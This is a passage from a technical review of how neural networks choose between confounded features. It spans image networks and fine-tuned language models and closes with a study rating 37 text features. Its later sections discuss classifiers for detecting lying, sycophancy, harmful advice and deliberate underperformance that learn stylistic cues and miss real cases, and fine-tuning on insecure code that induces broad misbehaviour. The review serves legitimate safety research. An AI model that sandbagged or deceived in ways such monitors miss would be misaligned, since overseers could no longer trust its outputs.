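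The formula also suggests why networks kept using a linear feature after Shah and colleagues made it uninformative for one example in ten. A network that ignores the more complex slab features needs one extra bit for each of those examples, or about 4,000 bits for the training set of 40,000. If the compression account applies, the networks kept using the linear feature because learning a slab feature would have required over 4,000 more bits. Measuring how many bits a slab feature requires would be a good test of the account.

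Treating *L* as fixed is a simplification. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's description length as the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume of weight space to the volume of settings that behave almost identically to the model, so the number of solutions and the description length express the same quantity. The paper proves that the length of a sufficiently precise description grows mainly as λ log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples and λ reflects how quickly the volume shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. Each doubling of the data then adds about λ bits. If the complex feature has a larger λ, more confounded data would slowly increase the simple feature's advantage.

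### Predictions tested on networks

Marty and colleagues tested their formula on images of handwritten digits, using small fully connected networks trained to classify whether a digit was at least 5. In their main example, the digit always predicted the correct label, and its colour predicted it 75% of the time. The formula predicts that networks will use colour when trained on few images and the digit when trained on many.

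To estimate *L* for a feature, the researchers trained networks on increasing amounts of data in which only that feature predicted the labels. They added up how much worse each network predicted the next block of labels than the final network did. This method, called prequential coding, gives a low *L* to a feature that networks can learn from few examples.

They then trained new networks on images containing both features and recorded the training set size at which the networks switched from relying on one to relying on the other. Across tasks with different amounts of noise and complexity, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually rather than suddenly, as the formula predicts they would.

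In another of their tasks, the digit was the simpler feature but predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. A strip of pixels at the edge of the image, combined with the colour, predicted the label perfectly, but using this combination required memorising 100 patterns. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate amounts of data and on the combination at larger amounts, even though the combination was not the intended feature.

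The high correlation is good evidence that the difficulty of learning a feature by itself predicts when networks will use it if other features are also available. But the evidence comes from only one simple type of network, and it can't cover cases where both features are perfectly predictive, because the formula predicts no switch in those cases.

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) compare shortcuts that predict the answer equally well in training. They trained two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to find answers in a passage. In the training examples, the answer was always in the first sentence, which was also the sentence that best matched the question's wording, and it was always the only phrase of the right type, such as a date. When these shortcuts conflicted, the models relied most on the answer's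 position. On multiple-choice questions, models relied more on a word associated with correct options than on an option's overlap with the passage.

Shinoda and colleagues measured the description length of each shortcut with a version of prequential coding, using data in which only that shortcut worked. In seven of the eight combinations of two models and four datasets, the model preferred the shortcut with the shortest description among equally predictive ones. The exception was RoBERTa on the SQuAD dataset, where the model relied more on position, at 4.2 kilobits, than on matching the wording, at 3.7.

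### Simplicity depends on the learner

BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture but different pretraining. On SQuAD, the feature with the shortest description is position for BERT and wording for RoBERTa. The claim that networks prefer simple features is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the learner.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes this explicit by treating every measure of complexity as a language for describing predictors. At most 2^*k* predictors can have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer, so a language that gives some predictors short descriptions must give others long ones. Marty and colleagues likewise note that *L* depends on any knowledge built into the learner. They suggest that pretraining can lower *L* for a complex feature because the network has already learned part of what it needs.

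*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions even before training by gradient descent. But *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) shows that this tendency depends on the activation function, the depth and the spread of the weights. With one smooth activation function and widely spread weights, no function appeared more than once in 10,000 random draws.

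Marty et al. and Shinoda et al. avoid a circular explanation by measuring each feature separately. Their measure is closer to how hard a feature is to learn than to the length of an abstract program. It can therefore also reflect signal strength, since a network may need more examples to learn a weak feature.

The parameter counts for the DSprites cues are a cruder measure. They show the smallest network that learned a cue in training, which may be larger than the smallest network that can represent it. Parameters also don't each contribute a fixed number of bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that it is unclear how parameter count relates to effective complexity in fine-tuning (further training on a new task), and considers prequential coding better suited to that case. Urdshals and colleagues cite an extreme example in which adjusting only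 200 parameters fine-tuned a 335-million-parameter model to 90% of its full performance.

The counts still support the ranking of the four cues, but we can't use them to estimate how strong the preference should be. The constants in the bound are unknown, and if each extra parameter required even one bit, colour would be so much more likely than scale that ResNet20 should not have relied on scale at all.

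### Whether gradient descent ends where most solutions are

According to the volume hypothesis, the kind of solution that training finds depends mainly on how much of weight space each kind occupies, even though gradient descent does not sample at random from the weight settings that fit. Effects such as gradient starvation, for example, depend on the path gradient descent takes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes several versions of the hypothesis, in which volume is the main influence apart from the loss.

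The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparing the functions found by training with those found by randomly sampling weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues saw close agreement between the two in their seven-input network, which they trained with Adam and a modified version of SGD because plain SGD could not fit the data. The agreement was significantly worse when they assumed a smaller spread of weights for the random sampling. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard 2020) reports a strong correlation across a range of architectures and datasets, with smaller differences that depend on training settings such as the optimizer.

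Other studies find larger differences. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared SGD with random weights that happened to fit a small training set. Wider networks generalized better with SGD, but not with random weights. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved a related result for matrix factorization, a simplified model in which a network reconstructs a table of numbers from partial measurements. As the network gets wider, random solutions become no better than chance, although gradient descent still works well. As linear networks get deeper, random solutions improve until they generalize perfectly.

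The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied networks whose weights could take only two values. With 30 handwritten digits for training, a typical random solution in the basic network classified 28.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 training digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also shrank in most of the paper's other comparisons, but gradient descent kept an advantage.

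All these accuracy comparisons use new examples of the same kind as the training data, so they can't show whether random sampling and gradient descent would favour the same cue on confounded data.

The earlier linear model, in which colour has twice the amplitude of shape, shows how far random sampling and gradient descent can differ. If both weights are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, about 70% of the settings that classify every training image correctly follow colour on conflict examples, and the rest follow shape. Gradient descent starting from zero follows colour every time. Counting solutions correctly predicts the favoured feature here, but greatly underestimates how often gradient descent follows it.

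Solution volume can also fail to identify the favoured feature. In the bright-pixel experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, networks trained with SGD favoured a different feature from those trained with Muon. Changing the optimizer does not change which weight settings fit the data or how much space they occupy, so volume alone cannot explain both results.

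## Attempts to make a network use the feature it neglects

The training data don't always determine which feature a network relies on, since a different optimizer can change it. Several groups have tried to override the network's preference. Shah and colleagues had no success with ordinary ensembles or adversarial training, so later methods intervene more directly. Some penalize a network for resembling another network that fits the same labels, and others erase the favoured feature during training.

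### Training models to differ

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) trains many classifiers side by side on the same labels. Each classifier's input gradient measures how much its top score would change if each input value changed slightly, so it is large for the input values the classifier relies on. The training loss is the sum of every classifier's usual classification loss and a penalty, which is the dot product of two classifiers' input gradients, added up over every pair of classifiers and every training example.

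In the model that scores images as *a* × colour + *b* × shape, the input gradient is simply (*a*, *b*). Suppose *a* + *b* = 4 in every model, so that all of them have the same classification loss. Two colour-only models have a dot product of 16, two even mixtures have 8, and a colour-only model paired with a shape-only model has 0. The penalty therefore favours the last pair, although the labels give no reason to. (Zero isn't the minimum. Weights of (5, −1) and (−1, 5) also fit the labels and give −10, so models can differ without each using one feature cleanly.)

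The researchers tested this on collages of four small image blocks: a digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and an object such as a car. All four blocks predicted the label in training. Each test set kept one block informative and randomized the other three. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in the collection on each test set, where 50% is chance.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
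|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this block predicts the label | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 models, different starting weights | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

All 32 models used the digit when trained without the penalty. Adding the penalty led some models to learn each of the other blocks from the same images and labels. This is good evidence that these networks can learn the other blocks, even though they prefer the digit. The gain was smaller on photographs of people doing activities, where the background always matched the activity in training. The best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1% on new backgrounds.

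### Disagreement on unlabelled images

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses additional unlabelled images, some of which are conflict examples. Its method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, that must each fit the training labels. On the unlabelled images, a second term in the loss pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, where one head's answer gives no information about another's.

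Lee and colleagues avoid training the heads to disagree as often as possible, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another on the unlabelled images is still using the same feature.

Independence separates colour from shape in the red-circle example if the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of red circles, blue circles, red squares and blue squares. Among the four rules that fit the training labels, only the colour rule and the shape rule then give answers that are independent of each other. If two heads satisfy both parts of the loss, one must therefore use colour and the other shape.

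Lee and colleagues report that DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group on a version of Waterbirds in which every training background matched the bird. An ordinary ensemble reached 34.8%, and their implementation of Teney and colleagues' input-gradient method reached 33.4%. The comparison with the input-gradient method isn't quite fair, because that method doesn't use the unlabelled images and had only two models here, compared with up to 96 in the collages experiments. After training on fully confounded MNIST-CIFAR, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy on images in which digits and photographs varied independently, while standard training and two methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts did no better than guessing.

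*Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a similar method, D-BAT, which trains models one after another and pushes each new one to make different predictions from the earlier ones on unlabelled images. It also worked on completely confounded data where earlier methods could not improve on ordinary training.

### Choosing among the models

This procedure produces several models that all fit the training labels, so the labels can't be used to choose between them. Teney and colleagues point out that their activity photographs could just as well be training data for recognising places. The accuracies they report come from using the test answers to pick the best model, so they show what a perfect choice would achieve.

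Choosing the better head can take very little extra information. DivDis uses labels for the images on which its heads disagree most, and on MNIST-CIFAR one label was enough. On the confounded Waterbirds data, it did better with four of these labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. A person could also choose without any new labels by checking which part of a training image each head responds to. In one MNIST-CIFAR example, one head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph.

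Choosing among different models helps only if one of them uses the intended feature, and their being different doesn't guarantee that. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) proves that 2*n* − 1 classifiers can all fit the training labels, with any two agreeing on at most half of *n* new images, and still each get no more than half of those images right. When two heads are enough in practice, it is because the second tends to learn another rule that is easy for that network, rather than an arbitrary one.

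Benoit and colleagues demonstrated this with a fully connected network and ResNet-18. They used D-BAT to train both on data in which the true label always agreed with two rules, one that the fully connected network tends to learn and one that ResNet-18 tends to learn. When the unlabelled images contradicted the fully connected network's rule but were neutral with respect to ResNet-18's, the fully connected network scored 89.2% and ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. When they reversed the arrangement, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and ResNet-18 scored 77.0%. D-BAT moved a network away from the rule it tends to learn only when that rule conflicted with the true label in the unlabelled images.

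DivDis and D-BAT also depend on the mix of unlabelled images. DivDis worked best when half of the images were conflict examples, and D-BAT when all of them were. With other mixes, accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR was up to 30 points lower. If the unlabelled images are confounded as well, both methods should fall to chance. On other datasets, switching from the best to the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training up to five models instead of two did not recover the loss.

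### Learning the hard feature first

Another approach is to train the network on the neglected feature before the easy one. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested how this affects a network's activations. Their network received 32 binary inputs and had to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

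These two features varied independently and had separate labels, and the network learned to predict both labels perfectly on new data. Yet Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations, while the hard one accounted for around 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing while the network was learning the hard one.

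Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap in how strongly networks represented the two features, but the easy feature still dominated. Part of the remaining gap comes from the measure, which counts only variance that follows the final answer. A network can compute whether a sum is odd or even in several ways, each with different intermediate patterns. Counting all patterns in the four relevant inputs eliminated the gap for networks taught the hard feature first, but the gap stayed large for networks that learned both at once. In one exception to the usual ranking, ResNets trained on single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour faster.

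The network output both features equally accurately. Shifting its activations along the hard feature's direction reversed its outputs for that feature without changing the others, and a smaller shift was enough than for the easy feature, because the hard feature accounted for less of the variance. The results above therefore do not mean that the network relied less on the hard feature.

But the imbalance can affect which feature a classifier relies on later. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations, using a new label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on the two features equally when both predicted the label weakly, but much more on the easy one when both predicted it strongly. This is roughly what we would expect from the linear model with unequal amplitudes, since its weights compensate for a weaker signal only when the classes overlap.

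It is less clear whether teaching the hard feature first would protect it in confounded training. The closest evidence comes from Shah and colleagues. Their networks kept some of their reliance on slab features after further training with a linear feature, but began to use it too.

### Erasing the easy feature

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, start from the idea that simple features are decodable in a network's early layers. They attach a small auxiliary network at an intermediate layer and train it to predict the label from the activations there, without altering the main network. At regular intervals, they freeze the auxiliary network and change the layers beneath it until it assigns every class the same probability. This is meant to make the later layers predict the label from other features.

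On images where the digit and its colour both predicted the label, the sieve reached 99.5% accuracy with colour randomized at test time, against 57.0% after ordinary training. It worked much less well on MNIST-CIFAR. Randomizing the photograph brought accuracy down to 48.9%, so the network had stopped using the digit, the easier feature. But it hadn't learned much about the photograph, since accuracy with the digit randomized was only 62.4%, against 58.1% after ordinary training. The sieve's result on this last test also varied by several points between runs.

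The sieve also requires outside information about which feature to erase. Tiwari and Shenoy chose its settings using validation images in which the unwanted feature was random. When they randomized the photograph instead, the selected network used the digit rather than the photograph.

On the activity photographs, the sieve reached 72.1% with validation images from new backgrounds, and ordinary training reached 51.9%. Some of that gain may reflect a weak baseline. Teney and colleagues got 62.0% on the same dataset with ordinary training on top of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50, a larger network than the one in the sieve experiment.

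### Where these methods break down

Yunis tried a method that uses only the confounded data. After training a small network on MNIST-CIFAR, he took the three strongest directions in each weight matrix and trained a new network that could not use them. He repeated this many times. Early networks relied entirely on the digits. In late rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors more than 60% of the time, while swapping the digits caused errors less than half the time. Before this shift, the networks learned finer and finer details of the digits, and they used the photographs only when most of those details were blocked.

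The same method made almost no difference in larger image networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ResNet-18s on ImageNet and measured how well a linear classifier could use their features on a new set of images. Blocking gave 30.4% accuracy, against 29.8% for networks that differed only in their starting weights. He suspects the networks relearned the same features in rearranged form, which satisfies a constraint on weights without changing what the network computes. A penalty on similarity between the networks' activations raised accuracy to 35.7%.

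That penalty then failed in small language models. The models learned activations that looked different, but the gradients of their prediction loss remained similar, and they did no better on new text than an ordinary ensemble. Penalizing similar outputs didn't help either. These results show that a model can satisfy a measure of difference without learning anything usefully different. The tests measured transfer to new data, however, so they don't show directly which of two confounded features a model used.

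*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that learning became harder when the researchers removed easy information from the training data, namely any difference between the classes' average inputs. This apparently held even for extremely wide networks. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* reports that pairing each MNIST-CIFAR image with extra data could guide a model towards the photograph, but that with other methods, pairing the images with digits seemed to strengthen the shortcut.

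Good results on one dataset also don't reliably predict good results on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark performed poorly on another. For example, DivDis nearly matched a rival method, JTT, on Waterbirds (85.6% against 86.7%) but was far behind it on CelebA (55.0% against 81.1%). Both methods could use group labels for tuning, and both datasets were the ordinary versions, in which some training examples break the correlation.

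Improving the training data may help more than improving the penalty. In synthetic tests reported in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), making the training environments more diverse improved selection of the right features more than any other change. Increasing the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 also helped, but with diminishing returns once the environments were diverse.

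### What this means for the two explanations

If gradient descent explains the neglect, a neglected feature should recover when its competitor is gone, as the digit did once the sieve had erased its colour. In the collage experiment, Teney and colleagues tried the penalty on squared outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues had designed to reduce gradient starvation, but accuracy on the three harder blocks stayed at chance. The same explanation accounts for this failure, because a penalty that depends only on the score leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged, as in the colour-and-shape model. The input-gradient penalty can change that ratio because it depends on each weight separately.

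But starvation can't be the only cause of the neglect. It doesn't explain why the network learned so little from the photographs after the sieve had removed the digits, unless the sieve also damaged what the network needed to recognise cars and trucks. It also doesn't explain the imbalance that Lampinen and colleagues found, since each of their features had its own label and fitting one didn't reduce the error on the other.

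The description-length account fits the order in which networks take up neglected features. If a penalty rules out the rule with the shortest description, the rule with the next shortest should replace it, and Yunis's networks turned to finer details of the digits before they used the photographs. The collages show a similar pattern. With eight models, the best one achieved 81% of the possible improvement over chance on house numbers but 31% on objects. With 96 models, the figures were 87% and 63%.

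Under the formula from Marty and colleagues, adding more confounded data never favours the complex feature. Training can get around this by using unlabelled examples on which the features conflict and penalising two heads that use the same feature. The order in which the features are discovered is weaker evidence for this account than it seems, because the digits are also high-contrast and may provide a stronger signal. Changing the contrast of each block without changing its shapes would help separate the two explanations.

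## Contests between features in pretrained language models

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict missing or upcoming words in a large amount of text, then fine-tune it on examples of a new task. When fine-tuning begins, the model can already represent many features of a text, such as its language or the tense of its verbs, and some are much easier to use than others.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how the amount of pretraining changes a model's preference between linguistic and surface features when both predict the label perfectly. They built 20 such tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while negative sentences had neither. The test sentences had only one of the two features.

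In one study, researchers pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They counted a contest between two features only if the model could learn each feature separately.

Most of the models passed that check, yet all twelve smaller-data versions mainly followed the surface features. Only the public version leaned towards the linguistic ones, and even it often followed the surface feature. RoBERTa could thus represent the linguistic features long before it preferred them. (The public version had also read news and web pages that the others hadn't, so the amount of text may not be the only cause.)

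Models with more pretraining also needed fewer conflict examples to switch to the linguistic feature. Warstadt and colleagues replaced a small share of the training sentences with conflict examples labelled by that feature. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched when the share was between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched when it was between 0.3% and 1%. Models pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. In one task, the public version needed only 10 conflict examples among 10,000.

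Among the surface features, models strongly favoured capitalisation but mostly ignored sentence length, even without any conflict examples. We therefore can't predict how easily a model will use a feature just from knowing that it is a surface feature.

### Extractability as a predictor

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured that ease directly in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They call it extractability and estimate it separately for each feature with prequential coding, the measure of description length that Marty and colleagues also used. Extractability serves the same purpose for pretrained models as decodability does for the untrained image networks.

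The researchers built 20 pairs of features from English grammar. In each pair, the target feature, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, always gave the correct label. They called the other feature spurious; one example is whether the sentence began with a word like "often". The training data contained sentences with both features, sentences with neither, and a varying share with only the spurious one. They then found the smallest share of spurious-only sentences at which the model classified almost every test sentence correctly.

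The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the less evidence against the spurious feature the model needed in order to follow the target. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract, models followed it even if the features always occurred together in training. This result is the most relevant here because both features predicted the training labels perfectly.

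In a simpler test, a small network read sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was whether a sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1, 200 contrary examples among 200,000 were enough. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network still made mistakes after seeing a large share of contrary examples. In that case, the target's description was about 1,000 times as long as the spurious feature's.

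Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to prefer one feature over another. A better test would be to change a feature's extractability before fine-tuning, for example by training the model on a related task.

The pattern also appears when a model learns from rewards. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt contained a target feature and negatively if it didn't. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of it. When the two features always agreed in training, the model earned more reward on prompts where they disagreed if the target was relatively easy to extract. For harder targets, the model stopped following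 the spurious feature only when between 1% and 50% of the training prompts contained it without the target.

Results were mixed on prompts that contained only the target feature, a combination absent from training. One reason may be that the training data fit two rules: write positively whenever the target is present, or write positively only when both the target and the spurious feature are present. Both rules give the same result on prompts with only the spurious feature, so those prompts can't show which rule the model learned.

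### A tournament among 37 features

A 2026 study by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a single number per feature could predict the outcome of such contests. In its leading example, the intended task is to tell code from prose, but all the code in the training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. A language model fine-tuned on these data relied on language, and so labelled Spanish prose as code and English code as prose.

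The study used 37 features, each with two values. Some concern style, such as whether the wording is formal or casual. Others concern structure, such as whether the passage tells a story or explains a topic, or content, such as whether it asserts something false. A program produced the rest by adding a mark to the text, such as a random string of characters, or by changing the text throughout, such as by writing it in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits.

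These features form 666 pairs, of which 663 allowed all four combinations of values. The author trained models on each of those 663 pairs both ways round, for example on Spanish code against English prose and then on English code against Spanish prose. This gave 1,326 contests, mostly on Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each one for both features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, so topic did not predict the label. Passage length was matched only in the test data, but it predicted the winning feature 53% of the time, close to chance.

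The author compared two ways of making a classifier. Fine-tuning adjusted all the model's weights until it gave the right answer, X or Y, after reading a passage. The other method left the model unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations, averaged over the whole passage.

### One rating per feature

To score a contest, the author measured how strongly the classifier favoured one feature's answer on the two kinds of conflict example. Suppose Spanish code is X and English prose is Y. On Spanish prose, language predicts X and code predicts Y. On English code, the predictions are reversed. The score for language against code is

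*M* = ½ [log(P(X)/P(Y)) on Spanish prose + log(P(Y)/P(X)) on English code],

averaged over the passages of each kind. *M* is positive if the classifier mostly follows language and negative if it mostly follows code. A general tendency to answer X raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels. The unit is the nat, and a score of 5 nats corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1.

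The study then gives every feature a strength *s*, chosen so that *M* is as close as possible to the difference between two strengths:

*M*(language, code) ≈ *s*(language) − *s*(code).

Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way. If language had a strength of 8, code 3 and hedging 1, language should beat code by 5 nats and hedging by 7, and code should beat hedging by 2. Adding the same number to every strength would not change these margins.

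The ratings were tested by predicting the winner of each pair from strengths recalculated without that pair's result. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. This is strong evidence that a feature's strength carries over from one pairing to another.

Such ratings can work only if the contests are nearly transitive. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

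The ranking was also similar in other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the probe rankings for four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the original ranking. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92.

### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

For a probe, a short calculation explains why strengths should subtract. Suppose a passage's average activation is a baseline plus a contribution from each feature:

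*h* = *h*₀ + ½ *p***u** + ½ *q***v**.

Here *p* is +1 for Spanish and −1 for English, and *q* is +1 for code and −1 for prose. The vector **u** is the difference in average activation between Spanish and English passages, and **v** is the corresponding difference between code and prose.

In training, *p* and *q* are always equal. The average for Spanish code is *h*₀ + ½(**u** + **v**), and the average for English prose is *h*₀ − ½(**u** + **v**). The simplest linear probe scores a passage along the direction between these averages, **u** + **v**, and places its threshold at their midpoint, *h*₀.

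Spanish prose has *p* = +1 and *q* = −1, so it lies at *h*₀ + ½(**u** − **v**). Its score is

½(**u** + **v**) · (**u** − **v**) = ½(|**u**|² − |**v**|²).

The two terms containing **u** · **v** cancel, even if the vectors point in similar directions. If **u** is longer, the Spanish passage gets a positive score and the probe outputs X, while English code gets the opposite score and the probe outputs Y. Language determines the output in both cases. If **u** has length 3 and **v** has length 2, for example, the scores are +2.5 and −2.5.

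Each feature's strength is therefore half the squared length of its activation difference. The length is squared for the same reason that amplitude counted twice in the colour-and-shape model.

The calculation is exact only for a probe that assigns each passage to the nearer class average, and only if the features' contributions are additive. The study's probes were logistic classifiers with a strong penalty on large weights, which should behave similarly. The measured activation differences predicted the probe strengths well, even for unusual features such as leetspeak and text in capitals.

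Activation differences averaged over the whole passage had a rank correlation of 0.63 with fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.85 for differences at the final token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Planted marks were much stronger in fine-tuning than their average activations would suggest. This makes sense for a random string that appears once, because averaging dilutes it, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to that one place.

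For probes, signal strength explains most of the ranking without considering the complexity of the features. The calculation doesn't fully account for fine-tuning, which can change how the model computes a feature.

### Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice

Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest.

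This could cause problems for anyone training a classifier to detect bad behaviour. Suppose a developer wants to detect when a model deliberately underperforms, but has to generate all the examples of this by a special procedure. If the procedure gives those examples a recognisable style, the classifier may learn to detect the style and miss real cases.

Making the lies more blatant helped less than one might expect. In a contest between emotional tone and lying, every sentence of the false passages was a dramatic lie. One calm passage stated that clockwork engines beneath the Atlantic caused the tides. The fine-tuned model still classified it by its unemotional tone, with a score of 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1. A small model may miss subtle falsehoods, but that can hardly explain this result.

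When the losing feature could be made more extreme, doing so moved fine-tuned models towards it by 3.7 nats on average. This reversed 58% of the closest contests, but clear wins were often by 10 nats or more, which is well above the average shift. Probes moved by only 0.22 nats, and the winner changed in one of 663 contests.

The author repeated the contests involving these safety-related features on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. In fine-tuning, every feature was stronger than in the smaller model. Harmful advice improved a lot, while the others improved less and mostly remained weak. The improvement was smaller with probes. A larger model therefore seems to reduce the problem but not remove it.

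The preference also carried over from labelling to behaviour. In tests with an earlier set of 21 features, the author trained models to behave differently on the two classes, for example cheerful on one and gloomy on the other. In contests that were not close, the models' behaviour on conflict examples matched the feature the classifier had used in about 90% of cases. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, gave almost the same figure.

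### Naming the intended feature

A language model can also be told which feature matters. The Redwood study tested prompts that described the intended feature and told the model to ignore everything else. With fine-tuning, these prompts made the model rely more on the named feature in the large majority of contests, including most of those the feature had been losing. At 27 billion parameters, they worked well even when the named feature was lying. Some of the strongest features did worse when named, perhaps because they had little room to improve.

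Naming barely affected the probes, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced the model's activations on it. The instruction changed the model's answer but had little effect on how the model represented the passage.

In a second study, *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker effect. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic problems. Each gave two numbers, the second 4 larger than the first, and the answer was the number halfway between them. The model could learn to add 2 to the first number or subtract 2 from the second, and both rules fit every example exactly. The rules give different answers for other pairs. For example, given 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

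After ordinary fine-tuning, the model followed the first rule on 65.3% of such tests and the second on 34.7%. Besides their position, the rules differ in that one uses addition and the other subtraction, and the researchers wrote the first number in Chinese numerals and the second in English words. Any of these differences could explain the preference.

Naming the relevant number in the training prompts raised accuracy from 34.7% to 51.6% when the second number was the intended one, but lowered it from 65.3% to 54.2% when the first number was. Naming made almost no difference on average across four ways of describing the intended rule.

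A different loss worked far better. For each example, Gao and colleagues calculated the ordinary loss *L*₀, the loss *L*₊ when the prompt named the intended number, and the loss *L*₋ when it named the other one. They then minimised

*L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋),

where λ and γ are positive constants. Subtracting *L*₋ makes the training answer less likely when the prompt names the wrong number. With this loss, the model followed the intended rule on 96% to 100% of tests, even though the test prompts named neither number.

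It is not obvious why this works. Both rules give the same answer on every training example, so the last term penalises the model for an answer that would be correct under the rule in the prompt. The researchers say they cannot fully explain why the effect persists without the prompt. The direction of the penalty seems to matter, because adding *L*₋ instead of subtracting it, with the same prompts, gave between 60% and 96%.

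The two studies' results on naming may differ because Gao and colleagues removed the instruction at test time, while the Redwood study appears to have kept it. A model that learns to use a feature when told to may return to its usual preference when the instruction is removed.

A related technique deliberately uses this dependence on the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. Without the instruction, the model rarely showed the broader bad behaviour that training on such code can otherwise produce. Telling the model that it was evil readily brought that behaviour back, and telling it that it wrote insecure code did so to some degree. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that part of the reported benefit comes from using the instruction in training but not in testing, since a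 model can learn to make the behaviour depend on any fixed prompt, but it could not determine how large that part is.

### Adding examples that break the tie

Conflict examples labelled by the intended feature provide evidence missing from an instruction. In the Redwood study, the effect of these examples depended on how many there were, not on their share of the training data, for both fine-tuning and probes.

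The compression formula from Marty and colleagues predicts something close to this. In the earlier example, the complex feature became favoured after about 620 exceptions among 20,000 examples, and after about 350 among 350,000. The number of exceptions needed differed by a factor of less than 2, although their share of the data differed by a factor of about 30. A developer who finds a few hundred conflict examples may therefore not need to discard the confounded ones.

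The author also tried adding a whole third combination to the training data. To teach a model to recognise code, for example, one would train it on Spanish code labelled X, English prose labelled Y and English code labelled X, then test it on Spanish prose. Four rules fit the first two combinations, as with the red circles and blue squares, and the third combination eliminates only two of them.

| Rule for answering X | Answer for English code | Fits the third combination | Answer for Spanish prose |
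|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Y | No | X |
| Code | X | Yes | Y |
| Spanish and code | Y | No | Y |
| Spanish or code | X | Yes | X |

Adding the third combination moved nearly every contest towards the intended feature by 10 to 20 nats, which was enough to get the fourth combination right in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the competing feature had been more than about 12.7 nats stronger, and most failures involved safety-related features such as lying. It made very little difference when the competing feature was leetspeak.

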